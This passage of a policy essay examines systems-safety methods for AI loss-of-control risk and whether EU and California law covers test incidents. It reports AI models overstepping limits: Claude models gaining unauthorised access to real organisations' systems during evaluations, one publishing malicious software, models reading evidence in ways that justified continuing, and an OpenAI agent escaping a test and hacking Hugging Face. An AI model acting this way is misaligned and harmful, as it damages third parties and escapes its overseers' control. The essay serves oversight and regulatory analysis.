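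This lets a regulator ask whether the head of security can stop a project that the head of research wants to finish, and whether anyone has ever tried. These questions are more specific than asking whether the company has an emergency procedure. Mylius also suggests using such scenarios to check the coverage of safety cases and to decide where a company needs capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which it promises extra safeguards.

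The analysis is a demonstration that concentrates on one of 18 hazards and works out scenarios for four unsafe control actions. It covers only the period after the company starts using the agent, not earlier testing. All six losses it lists, such as lost intellectual property or a damaged reputation, fall on the company. Mylius notes that a full analysis might add others, such as harm to national security. A developer using the list to comply with a law protecting the public would need to add harms to the public.

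No AI company supplied data for the study, and Mylius does not claim that only STPA could have found these causes. The paper recommends that a developer assign one or two people to try the method on a single threat, then compare the results with those of its existing process.

### Gaps in the public record

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) examined how much of a developer's control structure an outsider can reconstruct. They combined companies' safety frameworks and risk reports with the EU and California rules to describe a generic developer that uses AI agents to write code. They then applied STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), a method related to STPA for checking a written concept before anyone builds the system. Analysts use STECA to find incomplete control loops, missing responsibilities and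 poor coordination between controllers.

Their model of the control structure has 21 rows, in which they found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The documents describe technical safeguards in some detail but contain much less about who is in charge of them.

| What the documents leave out | Possible consequence |
|---|---|
| Who assesses catastrophic risk and sends the regular summaries, who reports incidents, who may pause or restrict a model, and who maintains the access policy | Two teams may each assume that the other is responsible |
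| Who writes and updates the rules that the technical safeguards enforce | Exceptions accumulate, and nobody reviews their combined effect |
| Who may narrow a model's deployment, although a named officer may widen it before a full audit | The company can expand quickly but may hesitate to retreat |

SB 53 requires the risk assessments and the summaries, so the public can see that someone must do this work, but not who. The failure to identify who can narrow deployment matters most in an emergency, when staff may lose hours finding out.

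Carlucci and colleagues stress that these gaps are in published documents and may not exist in the companies themselves. The 2026 test incidents support this. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts, so somebody there evidently had the authority to stop them. Signatories of the EU code must also give the AI Office access to their unredacted frameworks, so the regulator may know more than the researchers could find out.

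The researchers also used FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method), which looks for harm that builds up through ordinary variations in people's work. In one pattern, a company grants more and more exceptions to its permissions while AI-written code grows beyond what its staff can review. Each decision is reasonable by itself, but people make them all under the same pressure to work faster, so together they can weaken several safeguards. A framework that the company updates once a year would not show this gradual weakening.

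### Tests connected to the internet

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests. In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident, from January. In all four, the prompt described the test environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. One model, Claude Mythos 5, published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it.

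The safety constraint was that a model under test must not reach real systems. Four parts of the control structure were supposed to help enforce it:

| Part | Role | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation partner, a company called Irregular | Provide a closed environment | The environment had internet access |
| Anthropic | Make sure that the environment was closed | It misunderstood the arrangement with its partner |
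| Log and transcript reviews | Show what the models were doing | They did not reveal the problem until July |
| Model | Attack only the fictional target | It discounted signs that the target was real |

The link between Anthropic and its partner failed first. Neither company knew about the open connection, which Anthropic attributes to a misunderstanding between them. In STAMP's terms, both had a wrong model of the environment and no feedback to correct it. The January incident came to light only in August. Anthropic says that checking every internet access path before the tests and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped to reveal the problem sooner.

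Anthropic's prompt then repeated the mistake to the model. As a result, the supervisors and the system they supervised relied on the same false information, much as the dosing plant's operator and controller would if both used the same frozen sensor.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. It revised this view after finding that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the network was real, the model usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The model therefore received feedback but failed to act on it. Anthropic has also engaged METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate.

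Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have occurred in a properly isolated environment. But isolation cannot be the only safeguard, because some tests need internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions after testers had deliberately given it internet access.

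The case supports the systems approach only partly. A misconfigured network is a faulty component, and a conventional FMEA of the test environment would probably have listed it. STPA adds the questions of who checks the isolation and how they would learn that it had failed. Yet neither of the published analyses would have covered these questions for Irregular's environment, because Mylius left out testing before deployment, and Carlucci and colleagues drew the system boundary around the developer's own organisation, which excludes an outside evaluation company.

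### Whether the law covers such tests

Based on Anthropic's account, SB 53 probably did not require the four incidents to be reported. Under that law, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count even if no one is injured, but Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. The remaining categories cover catastrophic harm and injuries resulting from unauthorised access to a model's weights.

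In the EU, the dispute is about timing. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, quotes Article 2(8), under which the Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" before a company places the model on the market or puts it into service. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, a Q&A page about the Act, describes the exemption similarly.

The Commission is nevertheless pursuing the cases. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating Anthropic and OpenAI, whose agent had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office has asked leading developers whether they run their models in environments the models cannot escape. *EU 'currently assessing'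 OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that formal investigations could open that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays both sides' arguments from the Euronews report. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". In his view, a company does not put an agent into service if the agent escapes from a test. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Act becomes enforceable once an escaped model affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaving a laboratory.

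The comparison gives a reason to regulate these tests, but it does not show that the Act already does. The exemption in Article 2(8) depends on whether the company has supplied the model or put it to use, not on any effect on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data. A simulation connected to the internet by mistake hardly fits that definition.

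The Commission has a better argument for models that later reach the market. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), it says that the duties on systemic risk run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". On that reading, a developer that sells a model in the EU must be able to show that it managed the risks during testing too. The argument would not cover a model that its developer never releases, and one of the four incidents involved an internal research model. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have not agreed on what the AI Office may do about a model that is still being tested by its developer.

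Apollo Research argues that the Act can apply once a company deploys a system internally, even if the company never sells it. If so, the Act could cover the coding agents that Carlucci and colleagues studied but not the tests that went wrong at Anthropic. Developers would then have a reason to describe internal use as testing for as long as possible.

SB 53 avoids this problem because the framework it requires must cover internal use, but its threshold for reporting incidents is high. An escape that injures nobody and involves an unreleased model could therefore fall outside the reporting duties in both California and the EU. The EU code could narrow this gap, because its signatories have promised to reassess risks after serious incidents and to add safeguards when risks are no longer acceptable. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggests that regulators check whether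 they have done so. But the code is a way to comply with Article 55, so if that article does not apply to a test, the AI Office may have little power to enforce a promise about it.

### Whether systems analysis would strengthen the duties

Carlucci and colleagues recommend that developers use systems methods alongside model evaluations, and that regulators use the results to ask for more specific information. SB 53, for example, requires a framework to describe "internal governance practices". A regulator could instead ask who gives each safety-critical command, what information that person relies on and how quickly the command takes effect. An inspector could check the answers without estimating probabilities. If Anthropic and Irregular had been required to name the person who verified that the test environment was isolated, they might have discovered their misunderstanding before the first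 test.

One objection is that the results depend on the analyst. Mylius listed 13 parts for an AI agent working inside a developer. For a similar setting, Carlucci and colleagues used 15 controllers in their STECA and only three in their STPA. They accept that other analysts would probably find different hazards, but reply that the methods allow others to audit such judgments. That helps a regulator examine one company, but it does not make two companies' analyses comparable. A company could also shorten its list of hazards by drawing a narrow boundary around the system it analyses. Regulators could limit this by prescribing a minimum set of losses, including harm to the public, and by requiring companies to include their evaluation partners in the analysis. Mylius would prefer developers to agree on common terms and boundaries through bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum. AI companies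 founded that organisation, so outsiders would have reason to want a say.

Missing data is a more serious problem for outside researchers than for regulators. Carlucci and colleagues declined to rank their hazards, because estimates based on public documents would look more precise than they were. Developers have the incident histories and staffing figures that a ranking needs. The researchers propose that companies publish aggregated indicators, such as the number and age of permission exceptions, and give the full data to an auditor in confidence. This would keep details of the safeguards away from attackers. But it would require trusting the auditor, and staff might manage the indicators instead of the risks.

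The evidence that systems analysis prevents harm is the weakest part of the case. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects whose correction would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. However, the pilot concerned the reliability of online services, the figure is the project's own estimate, and one of the pilot report's two authors also co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*. Neither Mylius nor Carlucci and colleagues measured whether their findings made a developer safer.

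It is also unclear how well the methods suit systems that might work against their supervisors. FRAM assumes that people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions. Barrett and colleagues, who built a list of prompts for identifying what could cause a loss of control, say their framework does not address alignment and does not yet fully cover systems with several AI agents or AI that modifies its own training.

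This evidence justifies requiring developers to name an owner, a stopping authority and a source of feedback for each major safeguard. The requirement would take little effort to meet and would address gaps that researchers have already found. The evidence is too weak to justify making STPA compulsory or treating a completed analysis as proof that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Regulators could learn more by comparing STPA with a developer's usual method on the same test arrangements, which earlier studies of STPA also did not do. The 2026 incidents are too well known to be used to check the results, so a developer would have to supply incidents that it has not yet made public.
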